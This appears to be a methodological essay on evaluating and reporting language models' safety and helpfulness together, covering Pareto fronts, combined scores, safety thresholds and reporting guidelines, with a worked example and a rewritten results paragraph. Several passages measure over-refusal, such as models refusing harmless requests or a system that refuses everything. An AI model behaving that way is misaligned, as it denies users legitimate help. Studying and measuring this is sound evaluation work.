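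Saturation can't explain the trade-off, because the source models averaged less than 1.8 out of 3 for safety, which left plenty of room to improve. The line isn't a fixed limit either. With Qwen 3 32B as the grader, GPT-5.1, which Plaut tested without further training, scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Phi 4 scored 2.69 and 1.74. The training data included examples of this much better combination, but DPO may not have been able to find it, or there may have been too few examples. The datasets for training on both scores had 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 in each of the others. Plaut also used only one benchmark and fairly small models, so other methods could still move models off the line.

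### Recent claims of better fronts

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do claim, in *BSO*, to have moved the front outward. Their training method learns from pairs of responses, using a helpfulness preference for each pair and a safe or unsafe label for each response. A penalty, *C*, sets how strongly the method counts an unsafe response against a model. They trained two small models on a public safety dataset, tested them on about 3,000 prompts and compared BSO with four other methods. They describe BSO as "the only method that shifts the frontier outward on both backbones", meaning both models.

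The main comparison has one operating point per method for each model. If BSO's point dominates the others, that is evidence that BSO is better at the settings tested. It doesn't establish that BSO has a better front, because the other methods might have done better at different settings. SafeDPO, for example, has a safety margin that could have been varied in the same way as *C*.

They did vary BSO's own settings on the smaller model, trying eight values of *C* and six of a second setting, 13 different versions in total, and used the best combination. The text mentions no separate validation set, so they may have chosen this combination on the same prompts they used for the final comparison. If so, some of BSO's lead could be luck, as with the 20 identical settings. The text also mentions no repeated training runs or error bars. With 3,000 prompts, the noise from the choice of prompts is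 small, but two training runs with different random seeds can produce models that differ by more than this noise.

The researchers could have run a fairer test. Each training run for the smaller model took about 20 minutes on one processor, so training all five methods at five settings with three seeds each (75 runs) would have taken about 25 hours. They did repeat the evaluation of the larger model with another judge, DeepSeek-V4, which also gave BSO the highest scores for both helpfulness and safety. This makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one grader.

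*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing fronts. Its method, RACO, is for cases where a training step that improves helpfulness would worsen harmlessness, or the reverse. RACO adjusts the step to help both objectives where possible, and limits the adjustment to respect the user's weights. Chen and colleagues trained four models with RACO and two rival methods, using the same five weights on helpfulness, from 0.2 to 0.8, so readers can compare the methods at several levels of caution. They report that RACO achieved a better trade-off across these models, and that it was the only method to improve the balance consistently for two of them.

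The main text mentions no repeated training runs, error bars or hypervolume, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between the fronts is noise. The researchers adjusted one of RACO's settings for different groups of models, which may have given it an advantage over the methods it was compared with.

A separate comparison in the paper gives some idea of the noise. GPT-5.1 judged whether RACO's responses were better than a rival's, with priority on harmlessness. The published win rates are all consistent with 166 judgements each. If that is the number used, the margin of error around 50% is at least 7.6 points, and about half of the win rates fall within it. RACO's larger wins, such as 79% against one rival on a Qwen model, are well outside it.

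Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their method converges to a *Pareto-critical* point, where no small change to the model would improve every objective at once. This is weaker than being on the Pareto front, since a large change might still improve every objective. The proof also concerns the method's training losses, which can differ from safety and helpfulness scores on new requests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a critical point may not be optimal, and that the front they observe is not guaranteed to match the one they would find with unlimited data.

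## Weighted sums, products and other single scores

A Pareto front doesn't identify a single best system, because each system on it beats every other on one of the two scores. To pick one winner, researchers often combine the scores into a single number. The formula they choose sets how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth, even if they don't state it.

The most common formula is a weighted sum. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on safety,

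single score = *w* × safety score + (1 − *w*) × helpfulness score

Two other common choices are the product of the two scores and their harmonic mean, which is twice the product divided by the sum. The table shows all of them for the running example.

| Formula | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 88.75 | 90.5 | B |
| Weighted sum, 0.8 on safety | 95.2 | 94.4 | A |
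| Product | 77.6 | 81.5 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 87.4 | 90.0 | B |

A scores 2.5 points higher than B on safety and 6 points lower on helpfulness, so their weighted sums are equal when 2.5*w* = 6(1 − *w*). This gives a *break-even weight* of 6/8.5, or about 0.71, and A has the higher sum only when the weight on safety is larger than that. The break-even weight is uncertain because it depends on so few violations. If A had committed three violations instead of one, the two arms would tie at a weight of 0.80, which now favours A.

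A weight is easier to judge as an exchange rate. One point of safety is worth *w*/(1 − *w*) points of helpfulness, which is 1 with equal weights, 2.4 at the break-even point and 4 with a weight of 0.8. The running example has 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, so at the break-even point one prevented violation is worth 2.4 helpful answers. In real use, harmful requests are usually much rarer than harmless ones. If a service receives one harmful request for every 1,000 harmless ones, A prevents one violation for every 2,400 helpful answers it loses. Equal weights are then hardly neutral, because they value a prevented violation at 1,000 helpful answers.

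Products and harmonic means have no visible weights, but they still imply an exchange rate between the scores. Their advantage is that they penalize one-sided systems. A program that refuses everything scores 50 on an equally weighted average but 0 on a product or harmonic mean. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this reason for using a harmonic mean of safety, helpfulness and general usefulness. But a harmonic mean gives more weight to whichever score is lower. For a system with B's scores, one more point of helpfulness raises it by 0.57 points, and one more point of safety raises it by 0.43. When safety is nearly saturated, the harmonic mean therefore gives it less weight than an equally weighted average would.

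### Raw scores and rescaled scores

Saturation can make a safety score count for too little or too much, depending on the units. If every system scores between 97% and 100% on safety while helpfulness varies by 20 points, helpfulness will largely determine how the systems rank on a raw average.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report equally weighted averages of this kind in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. In one experiment, they trained versions of Llama 3 on pairs of responses selected from 16, 32 or 64 attempts at each prompt. The version trained with 64 attempts had a safety score of 97.50% and won 46.39% of helpfulness comparisons. With 16 attempts, the figures were 99.81% and 39.56%. The average favours the 64-attempt version, 71.95 to 69.69, even though its safety score corresponds to 13 violations on a test of 520 requests,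 compared with one for the 16-attempt version. That difference in violations is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same average gives odd results far from the ceiling too. It ranks a version trained only for helpfulness (30.00% safe, 68.32% of comparisons won) slightly above the starting model (46.73% and 50.00%). Both averages are below 50, so a program that refused every request would score higher.

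Authors sometimes try to correct the imbalance by rescaling each score so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. This is useless with only A and B, because each system gets one 0 and one 1 however large the gaps are. Adding a weak third system that nobody would choose, safe on 98% of harmful requests and helpful on 54% of harmless ones, gives A a large lead. The helpfulness scores now span 30 points and the safety scores still span 2.5, so A's rescaled average is 0.9 and B's is 0.5.

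Rescaling has made one point of safety count as much as 12 points of helpfulness, which is equivalent to a safety weight of 0.92. One violation in 200 requests now counts as much as 12 helpful answers. Even if all the systems were equally safe, their safety scores would differ by chance, and rescaling would stretch those differences over the full range from 0 to 1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the systems' scores causes the same problem. An author who wants to rescale should fix the two ends of each scale before the test, so that the relative weight of safety and helpfulness doesn't depend on chance or on which systems are compared.

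### Systems that no weight selects

A weighted sum can miss worthwhile trade-offs even when researchers try many weights, as they often do instead of defending one. The earlier example system, which is safe on 98.0% of harmful requests and helpful on 81.0% of harmless ones, is on the Pareto front with A and B. At the break-even weight, it scores 93.0, while A and B both score 93.2. At any other weight, A or B beats it by more.

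On a chart, systems with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The best system is the last one this line touches as it slides outwards. If the front has a dent, the last system touched is never in the dent, whatever the line's slope. Such a front is called *non-convex*, and *GaussianPSL* (2025) cites textbooks and papers going back to the 1990s for the result that weighted sums find only its convex part.

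The missed system matters mainly when a developer can't use the mixture of A and B that outperforms it on average, for example because they must deploy a single model.

*Tchebycheff scoring* can find such a system. It multiplies each score's shortfall from an ideal value by a weight and takes the larger result, so lower is better. Suppose the ideal is 100% on both scores and a shortfall in safety counts nine times as much as one in helpfulness. The system in the dent then does best, with 19 (from its helpfulness), compared with 22 for A and 27 for B (from its safety). *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that optimise several goals, found that a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scoring handled non-convex fronts better than weighted sums but still had trouble when the front also had gaps.

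How much this matters in practice varies. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a search method that doesn't assume convexity, on reducing bias in a model. The two fronts looked similar, but the weighted sums needed more settings to cover theirs. The search method's guarantee applied only to the training data.

Convexity doesn't ensure good coverage either. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, prove that weighted sums reach the whole front if the problem can be re-expressed so that each goal is strongly convex. This holds for an idealised form of language-model training in which training can choose any behaviour. But evenly spaced weights generally produce unevenly spaced results, because a small change in weight may move the model a long way along one part of the front and hardly at all along another. Their method measures the distances between neighbouring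 results and chooses new weights to even them out. If researchers train at only five evenly spaced weights, a gap or cluster in their results may therefore reflect the choice of weights more than the method they are testing.

### Two published formulas

Several papers on making models helpful, honest and harmless use the formula

single score = (win rate + honesty − unsafe rate) / 3

*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025), which presents a system called TrinityX, adds win rate and honesty, subtracts the unsafe rate and divides by three. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer, and honesty is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Subtracting the unsafe rate only shifts the scale, although the paper says it makes the result reflect the trade-offs accurately. The ranking is the same as with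 a plain average of win rate, honesty and safety score, but a perfect system gets 66.7 instead of 100. Safety has a third of the weight, and informativeness, which is close to helpfulness, is counted within honesty.

*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses this formula to evaluate its training method on several models. Two of the results are almost tied.

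| Model trained for honesty | Win rate | Honesty | Unsafe rate | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 84.85% | 82.20% | 30.80% | 45.42 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.80% | 61.45% | 6.19% | 45.35 |

The Mistral model produced unsafe responses five times as often, but its higher honesty score made up for this, so a reader who saw only the last column would think the two models were interchangeable.

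The same table has gaps where a rival method lacks a result, and the single scores match a calculation that counts each missing value as zero. Zero is the worst possible win rate but the best possible unsafe rate, so a gap can lower or raise a method's score. One rival, Aligner, has a win rate of 25.40%, an unsafe rate of 7.20% and no honesty score, for a total of 6.06. In another paper by the same researchers, Aligner has the same win rate and unsafe rate, but an honesty score of 20.9% brings its total to 13.0.

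Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, combine accuracy, safety and cost. They had an AI agent write harnesses, the programs that build a model's prompts and process its answers. Apart from a constant factor, they score each harness on each type of task by

*J* = accuracy × safety / ln(tokens)

where tokens are the units of text that the model processes and ln is the natural logarithm. The safety factor is the same for every task, so a harness that does well on the safety tests also gets a higher score for programming and mathematics. Mukherjee and Tanjim point this out and publish the separate results. On the three safety tasks, accuracy is itself the safety result, so safety counts twice. The safety result is also a single score already, half of it for refusing unsafe requests and half for complying with harmless ones. A harness that refused everything would get 0.5.

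They use a logarithm because a penalty proportional to the number of tokens would let the longest tasks dominate. Their harness used 672 tokens per example, and DSPy, a rival, used 2,229. With the logarithm, the extra tokens lower DSPy's score by 16% relative to theirs. But the size of this penalty depends on the unit, and it would have been 39% if they had counted in hundreds of tokens.

Mukherjee and Tanjim checked whether their result depended on the formula. They ranked 14 harness designs under eight scoring rules, including the original formula, weighted sums, a product without the token term and a count of Pareto dominance. Their design came first under all eight on the artificial tasks. On public benchmarks it came first under three, second under the four weighted sums and third under the dominance count, behind two other versions of their own system. This is good evidence that *J*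 alone didn't produce the lead, although four of the eight rules are the same weighted sum with slightly different weights. The running example would fail this check because A and B swap places between the first two rows of its table.

### Scores computed response by response

A formula that combines average safety and average helpfulness can't show whether the safe responses were also the helpful ones. Suppose a judge grades every response from systems X and Y on both.

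| Type of response | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and helpful | 50% | 0% |
| Safe but unhelpful | 0% | 50% |
| Unsafe but helpful | 0% | 50% |
| Unsafe and unhelpful | 50% | 0% |

Systems X and Y are both 50% safe and 50% helpful, so any formula based on the two averages gives them the same score. But half of X's answers are both safe and helpful, while Y always either refuses or gives dangerous help. The difference is visible in the shares of answers that are safe and helpful, safe but unhelpful, unsafe but helpful, and neither, which are usually laid out in a two-by-two table.

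Such differences can't be as large when safety is close to 100%. If a system is safe on 97% of responses and helpful on 84% of the same responses, between 81% and 84% are both safe and helpful. The share that is unsafe but helpful could still be anywhere from 0% to 3%. This share matters most because it counts the violations that could assist an attacker and leaves out the useless ones. The running example can't provide this table because its safety and helpfulness scores come from different requests.

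The scores may also come from different responses to the same request. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest*, present a method that produces separate outputs for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and can merge them into one. With each quality measured on its own output, the method scored 56.5 for Llama 2 7B on the three-part formula, ahead of TrinityX at 55.1. When all three were measured on the merged response, the score fell to 54.6, below TrinityX, though the method kept its lead on the other three models. Users receive one response, so the lower figure is the relevant one. Kashyap and colleagues call the single score "a coarse summary" and also rely on the separate results.

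Other researchers combine each response's grades before averaging. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) introduced the CoSA score for tests in which an operator's rules define what is safe. A judge grades each response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the CoSA score is the average of these grades after multiplying each by +1 if the response is safe and by −1 if it is unsafe. If helpfulness is graded as either 0 or 1, the score is 0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y.

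The CoSA score still contains a value judgement, because one helpful unsafe response cancels one equally helpful safe response. An unsafe response with no helpfulness, such as a gratuitous insult, contributes zero. Two versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.217 and 0.215, although 1.8% of the first version's responses were both helpful and unsafe, compared with 8.8% of the second's. The second version offset these with more responses that were helpful and safe. The paper reports these shares beside the score, so readers can see the difference.

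In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the CoSA score to compare two ways of handling the most serious risks. Offering safe guidance instead of a plain refusal raised average helpfulness from 0.169 to 0.259 and the CoSA score from 0.140 to 0.201, which they report as a 43.6% gain. The safety score fell from 98.4% to 95.9%, so violations became about two and a half times as common. Whether the change is an improvement overall depends on how serious the additional violations were, which the CoSA score doesn't measure.

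On a test made only of harmful requests, the same formula can instead let a few violations determine the result. In Si and colleagues' run of HarmBench, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was safe on 98.3% of requests, but its CoSA score was −0.003, slightly worse than that of a program that refuses everything. Nearly all its safe responses were refusals that gave almost no help, so the helpful content in the remaining 1.7% outweighed them. How much a violation affects this score therefore depends on how many harmless requests the test contains.

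Yuan and colleagues trained OpenAI's safe-completion models with a reward equal to each response's helpfulness times its safety, both graded from 0 to 1. Minor violations receive intermediate safety grades. A seriously unsafe response earns 0, as does a safe response that is no help at all. So that refusals can still earn a reward, the helpfulness grade also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation of the refusal or a safer alternative.

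### Helpfulness among safe responses

Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness over safe responses only, so the average can change just because a different set of responses is safe. The table shows three invented models that each respond to 100 requests. A full answer gets a helpfulness grade of 4 and a refusal gets 1.

| Model | Safe full answers | Safe refusals | Unsafe answers | Safety score | Mean helpfulness of safe responses |
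|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90% | 3.00 |
| Ten refusals become unsafe answers | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 3.25 |
| Ten unsafe answers become refusals | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 2.80 |

All three models give 60 safe and full answers. The least safe model has the highest average because its worst-graded safe responses have dropped out of the calculation, and the safest has the lowest because it has added refusals. An author can avoid this problem by also reporting the number of safe and helpful answers per 100 requests, counting requests that received unsafe responses among the 100.

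This effect can't explain Yuan and colleagues' largest gain, of more than one point on malicious prompts. Suppose the two matched versions were safe on 87% and 90% of those prompts, as human reviewers found in the sample they checked, and that responses to prompts both versions handled safely kept the same grades. A change in which responses were safe could then raise the average by less than half a point. The effect could account for some of the small gain on dual-use prompts, where the new method also changed the safety score.

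A harmful request may also limit how high a helpfulness grade its responses can get. Huang and colleagues sampled a model's responses to prompts from a safety dataset and had another model grade their helpfulness from 1 to 5. Over 30% got the lowest grade, and sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 didn't raise the best grades. They conclude that prompts with a single purpose cause much of the conflict between safety and helpfulness, and they rewrite such prompts to include a legitimate need as well.

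The grading rule may explain part of the result, since a plain refusal gets a low grade even when it is the right response. Averaging these grades with those for ordinary requests would make a model look less helpful just because the test contained more harmful requests. The grades for harmful and ordinary requests therefore need separate tables.

### The case for a single score

The best argument for single scores is that a company deploying one model has to rank the candidates, and it will apply its priorities even if it doesn't write them down. Software that searches through many designs also needs a rule for deciding which to keep. Mukherjee and Tanjim, for example, kept a new harness only if it improved a weighted sum of accuracy, safety and token use, in which saving 1,000 tokens counted as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy. Anyone can understand that weighting and disagree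 with it, although their appendix also describes code with a token penalty ten times as large.

In their search, the agent that proposed new designs could read the separate scores and detailed records of each run as well as the single score. When they replaced the detailed records with bare scores, the safety result fell from 0.781 to 0.754. The difference is small, but it suggests that a number good enough to rank designs may leave out information needed to improve them.

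Authors can also publish several sets of weights. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) scores models on six aspects of their reasoning and offers seven weightings for different uses. Its "Safety Priority" weighting gives 0.25 to reasoning free of contradictions and only 0.05 to giving the same answer every time, on the grounds that contradictions matter more in a safety review. The paper also avoids giving near-equal weights to two aspects with a correlation of 0.93, since that would count almost the same quality twice.

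When a report compares two arms, the break-even weight also lets readers apply their own priorities, and it takes only one number. For example, the report can say "A is better if a point of safety is worth more than 2.4 points of helpfulness." With equally weighted averages, such as 90.5 against 88.75, readers can't do this because the weights are already fixed.

### Safety thresholds

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can always make up for any loss of safety. Deployers who reject this trade-off can set a minimum safety score and choose the most helpful system that meets it. This minimum is an absolute level, whereas a non-inferiority margin limits the loss relative to a baseline.

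A deployer would choose B with a minimum of 95% and A with a minimum of 99%. With a minimum of 98%, they would choose the system in the dent in the front, which no weighted sum selects. The rule is easy to explain and doesn't require an exchange rate between violations and helpful answers.

A system below the minimum safety score is rejected however helpful it is, and safety above the minimum doesn't count. With a minimum of 95%, B ranks above A even though B had six violations and A had one. A deployer who cares about safety above the minimum can use a weighted sum to choose among the systems that qualify.

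Chance can also affect which systems qualify. B's observed score of 97.0% is above the 95% minimum, but its Wilson interval extends down to 93.6%. A deployer who wants good evidence that the true score meets the minimum should check that the lower end of the interval does. A, whose interval starts at 97.2%, would then pass and B would fail, which reverses the choice. Testing B on more prompts might show that it qualifies.

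Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, apply a related rule to filters that check a model's responses during use. The filters run in order of priority, each comparing a score, such as the estimated danger of a response, with a threshold. The first filter whose threshold is exceeded determines the system's action, such as declining to answer. The developer sets a limit in advance on the average penalty for each filter's action, so a limit can also restrict needless refusals. The software then uses a sample of prompts and responses to find thresholds that keep these penalties within their limits and minimize the remaining one.

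In their experiment, they looked for the most helpful responses subject to two safety constraints and one on uncertainty, and each controlled risk came close to its target. The mathematical guarantee on these risks holds on average for new requests that resemble the sample, but not for requests from attackers who study the filters and adapt to get past them.

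## Reporting guidelines and a rewritten results section

Readers can apply their own weights or safety thresholds only if a paper includes the separate scores, the counts behind them and the protocol. Several organisations have published reporting guidelines, but most focus on what a model can do rather than what it refuses, so authors have to adapt them to results that combine safety and helpfulness.

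### What the guidelines ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guideline, and covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It lists 28 reporting criteria, of which at most 23 apply to any one test. Most criteria have a minimum level and a level for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level, and full credit also requires the number of runs. For an automatic judge, the minimum is to state whether anyone compared it with human graders or another judge, and full credit requires a measure of agreement.

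Agreement between a judge and human reviewers can be misleading when scores are near 100%. In the running example, if B's true violation rate on the test is 3%, a judge that never flags anything would agree with a perfect human reviewer on 97% of B's responses. Safety papers should therefore report the judge's true and false positive rates instead.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guideline for automated tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), under the draft, evaluators should quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers wanted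 the draft to also cover the severity of failures and the variation between repeated runs, which would help readers of safety scores too.

A companion publication on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the items in a test from its expected accuracy on similar items. ExecutiveGov reports that the two can require different calculations. NIST favours generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate the models' performance and the items' difficulty together, and demonstrated them on 22 language models and three capability tests. The running example has only seven violations, so a mixed model would have little data for estimating which requests are difficult.

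NIST's later drafts deal with other subjects. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) helps organisations design their own assessments, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on measuring how much AI improves people's performance.

NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guideline, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. The guideline builds on the NIST draft. It requires the same grading for every model but lets prompts and settings differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. It does not cover refusal testing or the interpretation of results, and a joint safety and helpfulness result depends on both.

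*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), applies to evaluations of all kinds. It recommends confidence intervals for almost all of them and warns that a judge counting refusals can make systematic mistakes.

| Item | STREAM | NAAIMES | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | Number of test items, but not of failures | Keep full logs; choose the number of items by power analysis | No specific request |
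| Intervals | Yes, or another measure of uncertainty | Yes, or another measure of uncertainty | In almost all evaluations |
| Judge validation | State whether anyone checked the judge, and the agreement | Compare with human judgements on a representative sample | Disclose how far people audited the judge |
| Protocol per arm | Model version, active safeguards, prompting, changes to the standard test | Same grading for all; record settings and safeguards | Model version, settings and prompts |
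| Saturation notice | No criterion | Check when choosing a test | Report how closely the models' scores cluster |
| Both scores shown | No criterion | Measure components separately | No specific request |
| Weights justified | Justify the choice of summary statistic | Document how results are combined | Explain the choice of metrics |

Conference checklists are more general. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced one in 2021 that asks authors whether they reported error bars and experimental details.

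None of the three guidelines in the table specifically asks authors to show safety and helpfulness together or to justify a weight between them. They also don't ask for an interval for the difference between two systems. ISED tells readers to look for overlapping intervals, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. If B had nine violations instead of six, its Wilson interval would still overlap A's, but Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.02.

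### How much published results disclose

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

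Reporting on individual tests scored much lower than this combined figure. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the one on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores.

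The three researchers also helped write STREAM, and judging whether a report meets a criterion takes some discretion. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people assess most tests independently and by inviting the companies to object. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the results are a baseline and not a measure of compliance. The results may also make the industry's reporting look better than it is, because the researchers chose reports that were among the most detailed available.

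*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit of simpler details, assembled about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum output length. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside group had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

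Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards and databases, so their audit may have counted some of these settings as missing when they were reported elsewhere, such as a temperature given in a paper's appendix. Their absence from the leaderboard would still be a problem for anyone who copies a baseline score from it.

Readers can rarely compare independent reports, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold ignores sampling noise, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for general ones, but outsiders usually can't repeat the private safety tests in system cards.

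### Whether checklists encourage box-ticking

Authors can satisfy a checklist without making their claims more accurate. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. STREAM already has a loophole, since a report can earn full credit without validating its judge if it briefly explains the omission.

Reed and colleagues describe a case in which disclosing the test format wasn't enough. OpenAI stated in its o3 report that it had used the version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have saturated at 59%, but OpenAI didn't tell readers that the format could be hiding a difference between the models.

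Reuel and colleagues make the more practical complaint that filling in forms by hand takes a lot of effort and few developers have started doing so. Their own system collects most of the information automatically and gives no grades or pass marks. Without them, developers have one less reason to game the form, but also less pressure to fill the gaps.

Neither compliance study tested whether checklists lead authors to draw better conclusions, so the objection relies on examples. I think the examples support using items that require a number. An author can answer "Did you validate the judge?" without thinking, but has to examine the data to report that the judge missed 20 of 100 violations.

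### A results paragraph before and after

The two passages below are invented, including the new details about the running example. A paper that promotes method A might summarise its results like this:

> Method A achieves near-perfect safety (99.5%) and cuts violations by 83% compared with the baseline, with no significant loss of helpfulness (p = 0.13). Its overall score is 95.2, against 94.4 for the baseline. Method A is therefore a Pareto improvement.

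Every number in this paragraph is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A corrected version could begin with the protocol and the separate scores:

> Both arms use the same base model and differ only in safety training. Each answered the same 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests once, at the same temperature and length limit, with no system prompt or filter. We tuned both arms on a separate set of requests, trying ten settings per arm. One version of the judge graded all responses. Before the test, we set the largest acceptable loss of helpfulness at 5 points and decided to count refusals separately.

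| Outcome | B (95% interval) | A (95% interval) | A minus B, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 194 of 200, 97.0% (93.6% to 98.6%) | 199 of 200, 99.5% (97.2% to 99.9%) | +2.5 (−0.3 to +5.9) |
| Helpful responses to harmless requests | 168 of 200, 84.0% (78.3% to 88.4%) | 156 of 200, 78.0% (71.8% to 83.2%) | −6.0 (−13.7 to +1.7) |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 9 of 200, 4.5% (2.4% to 8.3%) | 21 of 200, 10.5% (7.0% to 15.5%) | +6.0 (+0.8 to +11.4) |

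> The intervals do not account for both arms answering the same requests. On six harmful requests only A was safe, and on one only B was (exact McNemar test, p = 0.13). On 16 harmless requests only A was helpful, and on 28 only B was (p = 0.10). Reviewers who could see neither the arm nor the judge's verdict read all seven flagged responses, plus 100 unflagged responses from each arm. They upheld every flag and found no missed violations, but up to about four per arm could remain among the responses they did not read. They agreed with the judge's helpfulness verdict on 46 of 50 responses from A and 47 of 50 from B. A scored lower on helpfulness because it refused more harmless requests than B. Its score could be as much as 13.7 points lower than B's, so A does not meet our 5-point margin. A committed fewer violations, but both arms are close to the maximum safety score, and the test is too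 small to establish that A is safer. A has the higher weighted sum only if safety is weighted more than 2.4 times as heavily as helpfulness. We did not test a more cautious version of B, so we cannot say which method offers the better trade-off.

The intervals for the differences combine the Wilson intervals of the two arms, so the one for safety differs slightly from the textbook interval given earlier.

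Each change has a specific purpose:

- The counts show that the "83%" cut in violations was a fall from six to one.
- The note about the maximum replaces "near-perfect", because a high score on an easy test says little about harder requests.
- The interval and the margin replace "no significant loss", which left open a loss of more than 13 points.
- The separate count of refusals reveals a significant increase that the broader helpfulness score obscured.
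- The protocol lets readers rule out a filter, extra attempts or a poorly tuned baseline as the cause of A's lead.
- The human labels show that missed violations could still wipe out most of A's lead of five.
- The break-even weight replaces an overall score that gave safety a weight of 0.8 without mentioning it.
- The corrected version drops "Pareto improvement" because A's measured helpfulness is lower and the test can't rule out a real loss.

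### What fuller reporting costs

Human labelling is likely to be the largest expense in a test like this. The reviewers read 307 responses, which would take one person about ten hours at two minutes each. Reading the remaining 193 responses to harmful requests would take another six or seven hours and would remove the uncertainty about violations the judge missed. Most laboratories can afford that, but they can't afford to label tens of thousands of responses, so developers with large tests have to rely on samples.

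Using a model to grade responses lowers the cost of each one, but a larger test can still be expensive. The sample sizes calculated earlier for the claim "safer and no less helpful" total 2,780 responses, compared with 800 in the running example. Testing agents costs more because each task may take many steps.

The corrected version is also several times as long as the original. Authors can move the sampling settings and the reviewers' instructions to an appendix, but the table, the margin and the break-even weight belong next to the claim. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for their criteria, which gives some idea of the length of a full report.

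A report can legitimately withhold some details, because publishing harmful requests or successful attacks could help people misuse a model, and developers could train on published test items. ISED recommends sharing different amounts of detail with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the model's developer. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company give the sensitive details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing a single example test question with the dangerous parts removed.

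These concerns rarely justify leaving out total counts, intervals or the judge's error rates, which wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Results for narrow categories are more sensitive, because attackers could use them to find a model's weakest area.

### What a small laboratory should do first

NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritise. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises advice from the institute's French counterpart, which recommends that evaluators first establish which decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then start with light tests and state the limits of those tests.

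To report a joint result, a small laboratory should first save every response, verdict and setting, because this costs almost nothing and the information may be impossible to recover later. It should then run the safety and helpfulness tests on the same configuration of each arm and publish the counts with their intervals. Next, someone should read every flagged response and as many of the others as time allows. More prompts are worth paying for only after these steps, beginning with harder ones.

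A small laboratory should be careful with the NAAIMES rule of thumb that 70–80% of test items go to tuning and the rest to the final result. With 200 harmful requests, that would leave 40 to 60 for the reported score. Even if the model handled all of them safely, its violation rate could still be as high as 5% to 7.5% by the rule of three. NAAIMES also notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage. A laboratory testing a nearly saturated system should therefore tune on a small set and keep most of its requests for the final test.
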